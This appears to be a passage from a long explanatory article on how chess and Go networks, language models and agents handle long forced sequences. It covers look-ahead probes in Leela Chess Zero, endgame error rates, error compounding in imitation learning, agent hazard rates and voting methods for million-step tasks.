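The main test has 600 problems, 200 at each of three levels. The reference solutions average 2.8 moves at the easy level, 6.6 at medium and 11.9 at hard, where the longest has 37. Models received the board as coordinates, as a grid of numbers or, if they could read images, as a picture. In one condition they chose among four first moves, and in the other they had to find the first move themselves. Only the first move counted for accuracy.

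Bai and colleagues tested Kimi-K2.5, two sizes of Qwen3-VL, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and V3.2, GLM-4.6V, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. They didn't test any OpenAI or Anthropic models, and developers have released stronger models since, so the scores don't describe the best models at the end of 2026. For comparison, they ran KataGo and a tree search without a network, each with 200 visits. Each cell in the table gives the figure for four options first, then the figure for the open question.

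| Solver | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 80% / 65% | 40% / 21% | 33% / 19% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% / 28% | 28% / 11% | 34% / 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% / 16% | 24% / 7% | 32% / 6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 31% / 2% | 23% / 1% | 29% / 2% |
| Tree search without a network | 33% / 5% | 32% / 1% | 22% / 1% |
| KataGo | 97% / 49% | 75% / 46% | 58% / 43% |

Guessing among four options scores about 25%, or slightly more because some problems have several right answers. Most models scored close to that on medium and hard problems, and the open question shows the effect of depth more clearly. KataGo probably reads better than its open scores suggest, because it plays to win the whole game and may prefer a move elsewhere on the board.

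Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. On easy open problems, the larger Qwen model wrote about 18,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about 2,800, yet both got 16% right. To see how the models spent this effort, Bai and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to turn each written answer into a tree of moves. On hard open problems, 92% of the positions in Kimi's trees came after a wrong first move, and the right move came first in only 5% of answers.

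The summary score for search efficiency correlates with accuracy more closely than length does. Part of this correlation is built in, because the score rewards attention to the correct move. The score also counts all effort on wrong moves as waste, although a careful solver has to refute some of them. For closed models such as Gemini, the search trees come from summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out much of the search.

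Bai and colleagues sorted a sample of wrong answers by hand into types. The most common errors were never considering the right move, accepting a line without checking the opponent's best reply, and losing track of the board or its coordinates. Models also spread their effort over many plausible moves or abandoned a promising line too early. Misreading the picture of the board was less common.

When a model reasoning in writing never considers the right move, it fails as a search does when the refutation has a prior near zero. When it accepts a line without checking it, it has stopped searching on a wrong evaluation, as Leela Zero did with broken ladders. A model can also lose track of the board, which doesn't happen in KataGo because its search updates every stone by rule. Better move suggestions won't help a model that has the position wrong, but a program that tracks the board for it might.

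## How far ahead chess networks see

Unlike a language model that reasons in writing, a policy network leaves no record of the moves it considered, and a good move doesn't show how the network found it. The network might work out later moves inside its layers, or it might recognise features that usually go with a good move. Du found that Leela Zero judges ladders by recognition, but Leela Chess Zero's networks do seem to calculate, at least for a few moves.

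### Three tests for look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network with 15 transformer layers. Without search, the network is rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It keeps separate numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for any one square.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third half-move, counting each side's turn separately. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

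Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a solution of at least three half-moves. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple rules might be enough for those. They also removed those the main network failed, which left 22,500. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

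They first used activation patching, as in Du's study of Leela Zero, but copied the numbers for one square at a time. The changed board differed by one piece, chosen so that the main network preferred a different move while the weaker network's output hardly changed. They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third half-move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the first move's target, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

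The second test removed links in the network's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between squares. One head often carries information from the target square of the third half-move back to the target square of the first. Removing that link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect.

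Some other heads link squares the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. Jenner and colleagues cut the links leading out of the third half-move's target square, only in the heads matching the piece due to arrive there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Cutting the same links in heads for other pieces made little difference.

The third test used a probe, a small model trained to predict a fact from the network's internal numbers. Given the first move's target square, the probe identified the third half-move's target square with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a network with random weights reached 15%.

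A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, but the first two tests changed the network's choice of move. Together they are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions, because Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that the network had solved. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

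### Seven half-moves and a second line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves, which are the player's own third and fourth turns. The probe became less accurate with distance. On the seventh half-move its accuracy was low, though still better than for a random network, and Cruz places the limit of the network's look-ahead near that point. By comparison, a ladder across a Go board takes 57 half-moves.

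The effect also depended on the pattern of squares. It was strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere, but weak when the player's next move went to the square the opponent had just moved to. These patterns had similar effects early and late in a line, so the network seems to reuse the same mechanism at different distances.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the third half-move of one line often raised the probability of starting the other, so the network seems to take account of how both lines continue. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

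### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They used a *logit lens*, which feeds the numbers from a middle layer straight into the network's output stage to show which move the network would choose if its remaining layers did nothing. In many failed puzzles, the right move was the top choice at some middle layer, but a different move had replaced it by the end. They call these "forgotten puzzles". The forgetting happens within a single pass through the network, not during training.

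They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier correct moves had been played. When they repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles, the results were similar to those for solved puzzles, but the effects were somewhat smaller. The probe reached 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones.

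The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. But in 97.0% of them, the network's value output gave the player a better chance after the right move than after the move it chose, so these failures are execution errors.

Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the last layers. To test this, they altered the numbers at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new successes and 129 new failures.

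The same change solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer. Part of the gain must therefore come from a general push toward attacking moves, which tend to be correct in puzzles. The experiment supports the idea of a safety preference, but the 71.7% figure overstates how often the change restored an answer the network had already found.

Leela's policy network probably gets the forgotten puzzles wrong because such positions never occurred in its training games, so a preference that works well in ordinary positions carried over to them. The training method itself doesn't seem to be at fault. The network learns to predict how often self-play search visits each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average. Training on such positions would therefore have pushed the network toward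 the solution.

A newer Leela network can rank another move above immediate checkmate. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can give checkmate by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The paper attributes this to the network giving too much weight to defence.

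A test of move accuracy gives the same score to a network that can't work out a line and one that works it out but plays something else. The first network needs more layers, a better design or a search that does the calculation for it. The second already works out the right move, so different training or a small correction in its late layers may be enough. A modest search also helps the second network, because its value output rates the right move highly as soon as the search tries it. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's search recovers forgotten puzzles, but would need fewer visits if it took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

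### Endgames with known results

Endgame tables let researchers count a program's mistakes exactly. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested an older, convolutional Leela network on every three- and four-piece endgame position in which the choice of move could change the result. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that won slowly still counted as correct.

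Haque (2021), a thesis also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, adds a 1% sample of one five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. The table gives mistakes per million positions.

| Pieces | Positions tested | Network alone | 400 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 54,031 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 20.6 million | 2,306 | 35 | 4 |
| Five (one ending) | 830,716 | 18,573 | 857 | 278 |

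Even a small search removed more than 95% of the mistakes. The sharp rise from four pieces to five may be partly due to the choice of ending, which Haque picked because it is difficult.

Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by depth. For a won position, depth is the number of half-moves to checkmate with best play by both sides. For a drawn position, it is the length of the longest loss that a wrong move allows. The error rate of the network alone didn't simply rise with depth. It was highest at depths with few positions, even when those depths were small. With 400 visits, nearly all the remaining mistakes were at greater depths, though the error rate still didn't rise steadily with depth.

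The network's errors with a queen against a rook fit the idea that networks do badly on positions that were rare in training. Fewer than 4% of the positions in this endgame are draws, and the network alone went wrong in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. However, the share of draws comes from a table of positions, not from the network's training data. Haque leaves counting the training positions for future work.

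Depth to checkmate is also a poor measure of how far a player has to calculate. The longest win in the five-piece ending takes 131 half-moves. White starts in check and has two king moves that win, one that draws and one that loses. On its own, the network chose a winning move. It can't have followed the line to checkmate, but recognising a safer square for the king would have been enough.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared Leela with Stockfish, which combines a small, shallow network with a minimax-style search. Without search, Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela's in 1.32% and 1.07%. Stockfish did better with three pieces and in most of the five-piece endings, while Leela did better in most of the four-piece endings. When they repeated four of the endings with a 400-visit search, both programs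 made far fewer mistakes, and Leela stayed ahead by a smaller margin.

Some of Stockfish's mistakes were in positions that look easy. When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish made 87% of its mistakes while that pawn was under attack. The error rates are useful mainly for comparing Stockfish with Leela, because Sadmine and colleagues set both to a rating of 2,850. In won positions with a queen on each side, Leela's error rate was 1.57% in their test and 0.30% in the earlier test.

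### A pawn race, move by move

One of the four-piece positions shows how search can replace a right move with a wrong one. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and it is White's turn. Each pawn can become a queen in five moves.

White wins by starting the race at once. The pawns advance to d4 and g5, d5 and g4, d6 and g3, d7 and g2, and then both become queens, on d8 and g1. Material is level, but it is White's turn again:

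1. White's queen gives check on d3. If Black's king goes to a1, White checks on c3 and then gives checkmate on b2, so the king goes to c1.
2. The queen gives check on c3. Going back to b1 again allows checkmate on b2, so the king goes to d1.
3. The queen gives check on a1. Black's king now stands between the two queens and has to leave the first rank, so White captures the queen on g1 and wins easily.

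If White moves the king to b3 first, Black's pawn gets a head start. Black then moves first after both pawns become queens, and the game is a draw.

Leela's policy network gave the winning pawn move 35.6% and the drawing king move 34.8%, so the network alone would have played correctly. But on a scale from −1 to 1, its value output scored both resulting positions between 0.10 and 0.15, close to a draw. The score rose above 0.99 only deep in the winning line, once White's queen was on a1. With 400, 800 or 1,600 visits, the program chose the king move. The average score of the pawn move jumped at about 2,200 visits, and from 2,700 visits the program played it.

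The forgotten puzzles show the opposite fault, where the network's value output is good but its policy is misleading. Search soon corrects that fault, but in the five-piece ending it relied on the output that was wrong. In one position from that ending, the search abandoned a winning move after 36 visits and didn't return to a winning move until it had made more than 80,000 visits.

### Long puzzles without search

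The strongest chess networks now solve most puzzles in one pass. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested Leela's best released network on 100,000 puzzles, of which it solved 93.9%. On checkmates in four moves (seven half-moves), it solved 77%. In 71% of its failures, the solution was the network's second choice. A late preference for safer moves would produce this pattern, but ranking the solution second doesn't prove that the network had worked out the line.

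*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) tested image and video generation models that choose chess moves without search. The paper measured each puzzle's difficulty by how deep Stockfish had to search before it preferred the right first move. The table gives the video model's results.

| Search depth that Stockfish needed | Puzzles | Right first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,748 | 69.2% |
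| 2–3 | 1,246 | 47.5% |
| 4–5 | 537 | 44.1% |
| 6–9 | 317 | 41.0% |
| 10–30 | 145 | 44.8% |

The model's accuracy stays about level from depth 2 to depth 30. If it calculated a fixed number of moves ahead, its accuracy should drop sharply beyond that number. The model found the first move in 64.4% of checkmates that take four or more moves, so it probably recognises the kind of move that starts a combination. That is enough to pass the test, which doesn't check whether the model can continue the line.

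*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) uses a stricter measure that suits forced sequences better. A model has to predict the whole line, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The paper's chess model, QUEEN, did better than leading general language models on this measure and on first moves alone, in tactical puzzles and in ordinary positions.

General language models lose accuracy quickly as puzzles get harder. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 95% of beginner puzzles and 31% of expert ones, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 88% to 44%. GPT-5 wrote almost four times as much per answer. Developers have released stronger models since, and a hard puzzle isn't necessarily a long one. Small language models trained on chess still trail chess engines. In *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), engines did significantly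 better than every open chess-trained model on 300 checkmate puzzles.

### Playing strength and forced lines

A high rating is good evidence that a network handles the positions its games usually reach, including many short combinations, but weaker evidence that it handles any particular forced line. Most attractive sacrifices in ordinary games don't work, so a network can gain strength by scoring them low and, as a result, reject the few that win.

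Miłosz and colleagues found that a chess network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at full games. When they trained Leela's network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose more than that of any other version they tested, but its rating fell by about 260 points. That drop corresponds to an expected score of about 18% against the original network.

Their preferred method trained the network on games against itself, without search, and penalised it for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. The network's accuracy on checkmates in four rose from 77% to 81%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. The newly solved puzzles were ones in which the original network had ranked the solution second or third. The training recovered no puzzle in which the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5%. Tree search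 also takes longer to explore moves with a low probability, so the lines that further training failed to recover are among the slowest for a search to find.

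## How small error rates add up over many steps

An evaluator can choose the right step nearly every time and still fail at most long forced sequences, because one error is enough to lose. Suppose each step is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and nobody can repair them. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, the evaluator completes 100 steps 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99.9% accuracy.

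Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the longest task that an actor can finish with a chosen success rate *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An actor that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. The two actors differ by only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long. To finish 99% of its tasks, however, the second actor is limited to tasks of about ten steps.

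### One accuracy, several success rates

An average accuracy of 99% can also produce a success rate much higher than 37%. If the actor notices and repairs 90% of its errors before they do harm, only one step in 1,000 causes lasting damage, and about 90% of 100-step tasks succeed.

Now suppose the actor can't repair its errors, but they all fall in a tenth of its tasks. In those tasks each step goes wrong 10% of the time, so only about one in 38,000 succeeds. The other tasks all succeed, so the overall success rate is about 90%, although the average accuracy per step is still 99%.

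| Errors at an average accuracy of 99% | 100-step tasks that succeed | Fact about the task that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and final | 37% | Every step is critical, and the actor can't go back |
| 90% repaired | 90% | The actor can notice an error and undo it in time |
| All in one task out of ten | 90% | Some tasks are far harder for this actor than the rest |
| Independent and final, but only ten steps are critical | 90% | Most wrong steps don't change the result |

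The three cases with a 90% success rate differ in how likely later attempts are to succeed. If errors are independent, a second attempt at a failed task has the same chance of success as the first. If the errors all occur on certain tasks, a second attempt at one of those tasks will almost certainly fail too. An opponent who seeks out those tasks, as the ring adversary does against KataGo, can bring the success rate close to zero.

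### A won position that KataGo often loses

Wang and colleagues built a Go position by hand in which Black has several separate columns of stones and White has a large group on the right. Black wins by joining the columns to surround the white group. Black can connect neighbouring columns by playing on either of the two empty points between them, so whenever White takes one, Black takes the other. If White plays elsewhere, Black uses the free turn to join another pair of columns.

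This is easy for a human player. But when KataGo plays a copy of itself from this position, with Black to move, Black loses 40% of the time.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the length of the task causes the failure, since Black has to carry out the simple plan without a single lapse. If Black ever fails to answer a threat, White takes both points and cuts the columns apart. They compare the position to cliff walking, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which an agent crosses a grid whose shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. The penalty for stepping over the edge is far larger than the total penalty for the whole walk, so a learner that sometimes moves at random does better on a longer route away from the edge. Black can also reduce the danger by closing a gap on every free turn, but still has to answer each of White's threats immediately.

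If slips are independent and every slip loses, a 60% success rate implies a certain error rate per reply. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of replies, so it has to be assumed:

| Replies Black has to make | Implied error per reply |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 1.0% |

With ten replies to make, KataGo could get each one right 95% of the time and still lose two games in five. The true error rate could be higher, because White is also KataGo and may fail to punish a mistake.

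The 40% figure could come from random slips or from one gap that KataGo often misjudges. It might handle nine of the gaps perfectly and misjudge the tenth in 40% of games, perhaps because its network scores the white group as safe. Checking which move loses the game for Black would help to separate the two explanations. Random slips would be spread over all the replies, with slightly fewer at the later ones because some games are already lost by then. A misjudged gap would produce most of the losses at the same place.

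### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

A mistake that doesn't end the task can still make later mistakes more likely. Researchers first analysed this problem in *imitation learning*, which trains a model to copy an expert. The simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, uses recordings of the expert and treats each situation as a separate example. Recordings of careful drivers rarely show a car heading for a ditch, so a model that drifts toward one has had little training for that situation.

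In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the total loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the *horizon*, the number of steps in the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple reason. If the model errs with probability *ε* at each step, its first error comes at step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it does badly on all *H* − *t* + 1 steps from *t* onward. Summing over every possible *t* gives an expected total of about *εH*²/2 bad steps when *εH* is small.

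If a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and never recovers after its first error, it takes an average of 4.9 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. If the model always got back on track at the next step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The chance of at least one error in a ladder is never more than *εH*, so the bound on the chance of losing the ladder grows linearly with its length, not quadratically. The attacker loses the same amount whether the error comes on move 3 or move 50. The quadratic result applies to tasks in which damage builds up for as long as the actor stays off course.

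Interaction with the expert can reduce that damage. In DAgger, a method Ross and Bagnell developed with Geoffrey Gordon, the model acts for itself, the expert says what to do in the situations the model reaches, and the model trains on those answers as well. If the expert can recover from any mistake with little loss, the total loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. But recovery advice doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, questioning the expert doesn't improve on behaviour cloning.

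Later work changes the conditions under which errors compound:

- *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that a learner can beat the quadratic rate if it knows beforehand how each action changes the situation. Board games meet this condition, since their rules are known.
- *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) finds that a long horizon need not hurt behaviour cloning if the total payoff of a task stays within a fixed range and training uses the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. Experiments that favour DAgger, it notes, typically don't isolate the effect of the loss.
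- *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a worse result for actions such as steering by a small angle. Errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even in a stable system, because the model keeps reacting to the effects of its own imperfect actions. Expert recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent this.

### Must long texts go wrong?

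Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made a similar argument about language models. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning they write one token at a time and base each token on the text so far. If every token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. LeCun concludes that such models are "doomed". He repeated this at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun Calls Auto-Regressive LLMs Doomed at NYU Seminar*.

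If a model made an average of one error per 1,000 tokens and never corrected any, a 10,000-token answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. If it corrected 99% of those errors later in the text, the answer would be correct about 90% of the time. The argument that small error rates ruin long answers therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model corrects its errors.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but leaves it to experiments to determine whether errors are independent and whether they are permanent. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Fridman asked whether training might pull a text back toward the truth. A forum reply, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs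 Are Doomed"*, adds that a text can be coherent and true even if it is unlike anything in the training data.

These objections are convincing when a model can revise its reasoning before it answers, because it can notice a wrong line and start again. LeCun's formula fits better when each output takes effect immediately, as a move in a game does.

### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

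All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of an error-free run fall below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues checked each addition against the model's own previous total, so the drop wasn't just due to old errors carrying over. To find the cause, they edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

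Smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the conversation caused some of the decline. Length alone had almost no effect on very large models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3. But all of these models got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a history full of errors with more errors.

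Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reinforcement learning rewards success more than plausible continuation, which may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Removing old turns from the conversation also helped models without written reasoning, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

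*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors accumulated faster than they would if they were independent. On repetitive tasks, accuracy dropped sharply once the task reached a certain length, typically 10 to 300 items, which was far less text than the models could take in. The paper fits the drop with a formula in which errors at different positions affect each other, but the formula doesn't identify a mechanism inside the models.

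A rising error rate is easy to miss when all the test tasks are the same length. Suppose the error rate per step climbs steadily from zero to 2% over 100 steps. About 36% of 100-step tasks succeed, almost the same as with a constant 1% rate. If the rate keeps climbing at the same pace, only 2% of 200-step tasks succeed, compared with 13% at the constant rate.

Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up the values of many words at once, models without written reasoning failed beyond about six words. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words at 80% accuracy or better, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. A sum is easier than a true forced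 sequence, because a model can add the numbers in any order.

### Does the risk stay constant?

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by the time a person needs to do it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate* on this scale, meaning that if it hasn't failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is always the same. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length would square the agent's success rate.

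Ord's model predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. That is a ratio of 0.25, compared with the model's 0.32. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

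In February 2026 Ord withdrew the idea of a constant hazard rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports a new fit using the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard falls over time if the shape parameter *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The fitted *k* was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans.

The choice of hazard curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and about 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull fit does. Ord concludes that the 99% horizon is very uncertain.

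The falling hazard may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time per step on half its tasks and 10% per step on the other half. At the start, the average hazard is 5.5% per step. After 20 steps, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so the average hazard among the remaining tasks is 2.2%, even though it is constant within each task.

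Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve fitted across many tasks doesn't generally show how the hazard changes within each task. A Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 could come from tasks whose hazard falls, stays constant or even rises, so long as the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Fitting the same curve more closely can't distinguish between these cases.

Running each task more than once gives more information because the runs share the task's difficulty. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a half-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of an hour-long task does. If both succeed more often, the second half hour must be riskier than the first. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard and some evidence of a rising one for the most capable models. In the newer of two data releases, however, the evidence for a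 rise disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

Even with repeated runs, comparing short and long tasks is inconclusive because it assumes that the first half hour of a long task is as hard as a half-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. The 24-step task was the first half of the 48-step task. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With gpt-oss-20b and tasks of 48 and 96 steps, success on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer task.

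The same steps became harder when they were part of a longer task. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of this effect for Qwen and about half for gpt-oss. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, Qwen's error rate returned to the level of a short task.

The experiments used two fairly small models on an artificial task, so they don't show how the hazard changes for agents doing real work. But they do show that a model's error rate per step need not be constant, so raising the per-step success rate measured on short tasks to the power of *n* may not give its success rate over *n* steps.

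### A million steps without an error

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *D* discs the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length without making any single move harder.

Earlier experiments found that reasoning models solve the Tower of Hanoi with five or six discs but fail almost completely with more, which some researchers interpreted as a collapse of reasoning. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave models an explicit rule for each move, based on the move's number in binary. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, following the curve they expected if small random errors were accumulating.

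In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and made a separate call for every move. Each call received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. No call included a long history, so earlier text couldn't confuse the model in the way Sinha and colleagues describe.

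For each move, the program kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

For an error rate of one in 1,000, which is roughly what the model achieved on short answers, this gives:

| Lead required | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
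|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | Practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and the program made no errors. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. Voting on whole solutions works far less well because long answers rarely match in full. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on final answers only slightly increased the length of the tasks that models could complete.

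The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In a trial of 10,000 moves, two runs never made an error on the same move. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers, which were a warning sign of error, reduced these shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, a short text describes the whole position, and every move has one right answer. Voting also raises the error rate on any step where the model's most common answer is wrong, since more votes make that answer more likely to win.

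The same vote could show why KataGo loses the hand-made Go position. If it has a 5% chance of a random error on each of ten replies, requiring a lead of three votes would cut Black's losses from 40% of games to about one in 700. If it usually misjudges a particular gap once the game reaches a certain shape, most of the votes there would go to the same losing move.

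## Proofs and the judge that misses one wrong step

In the Tower of Hanoi, a program can count votes because correct answers match exactly. But two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no lines in common, so a judge has to evaluate each proof separately, and if it misses one false step, it may accept an invalid proof.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

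OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. A spokesperson said OpenAI tries to correct the errors it finds and withdraws papers it can't repair.

### Which errors are fatal

A proof is only partly a forced sequence, since its author can often go back and repair a false step. For example, a mathematician who finds that a lemma is false can look for a weaker one that is still enough to prove the theorem.

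The damage depends on how much of the proof uses the false step. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. In one paper, a reader found a calculation mistake in a lemma. The author corrected the lemma, and the main results stayed the same. In another, the proof of a lemma had ignored one of two defining equations, and the author no longer knew whether the main result was true.

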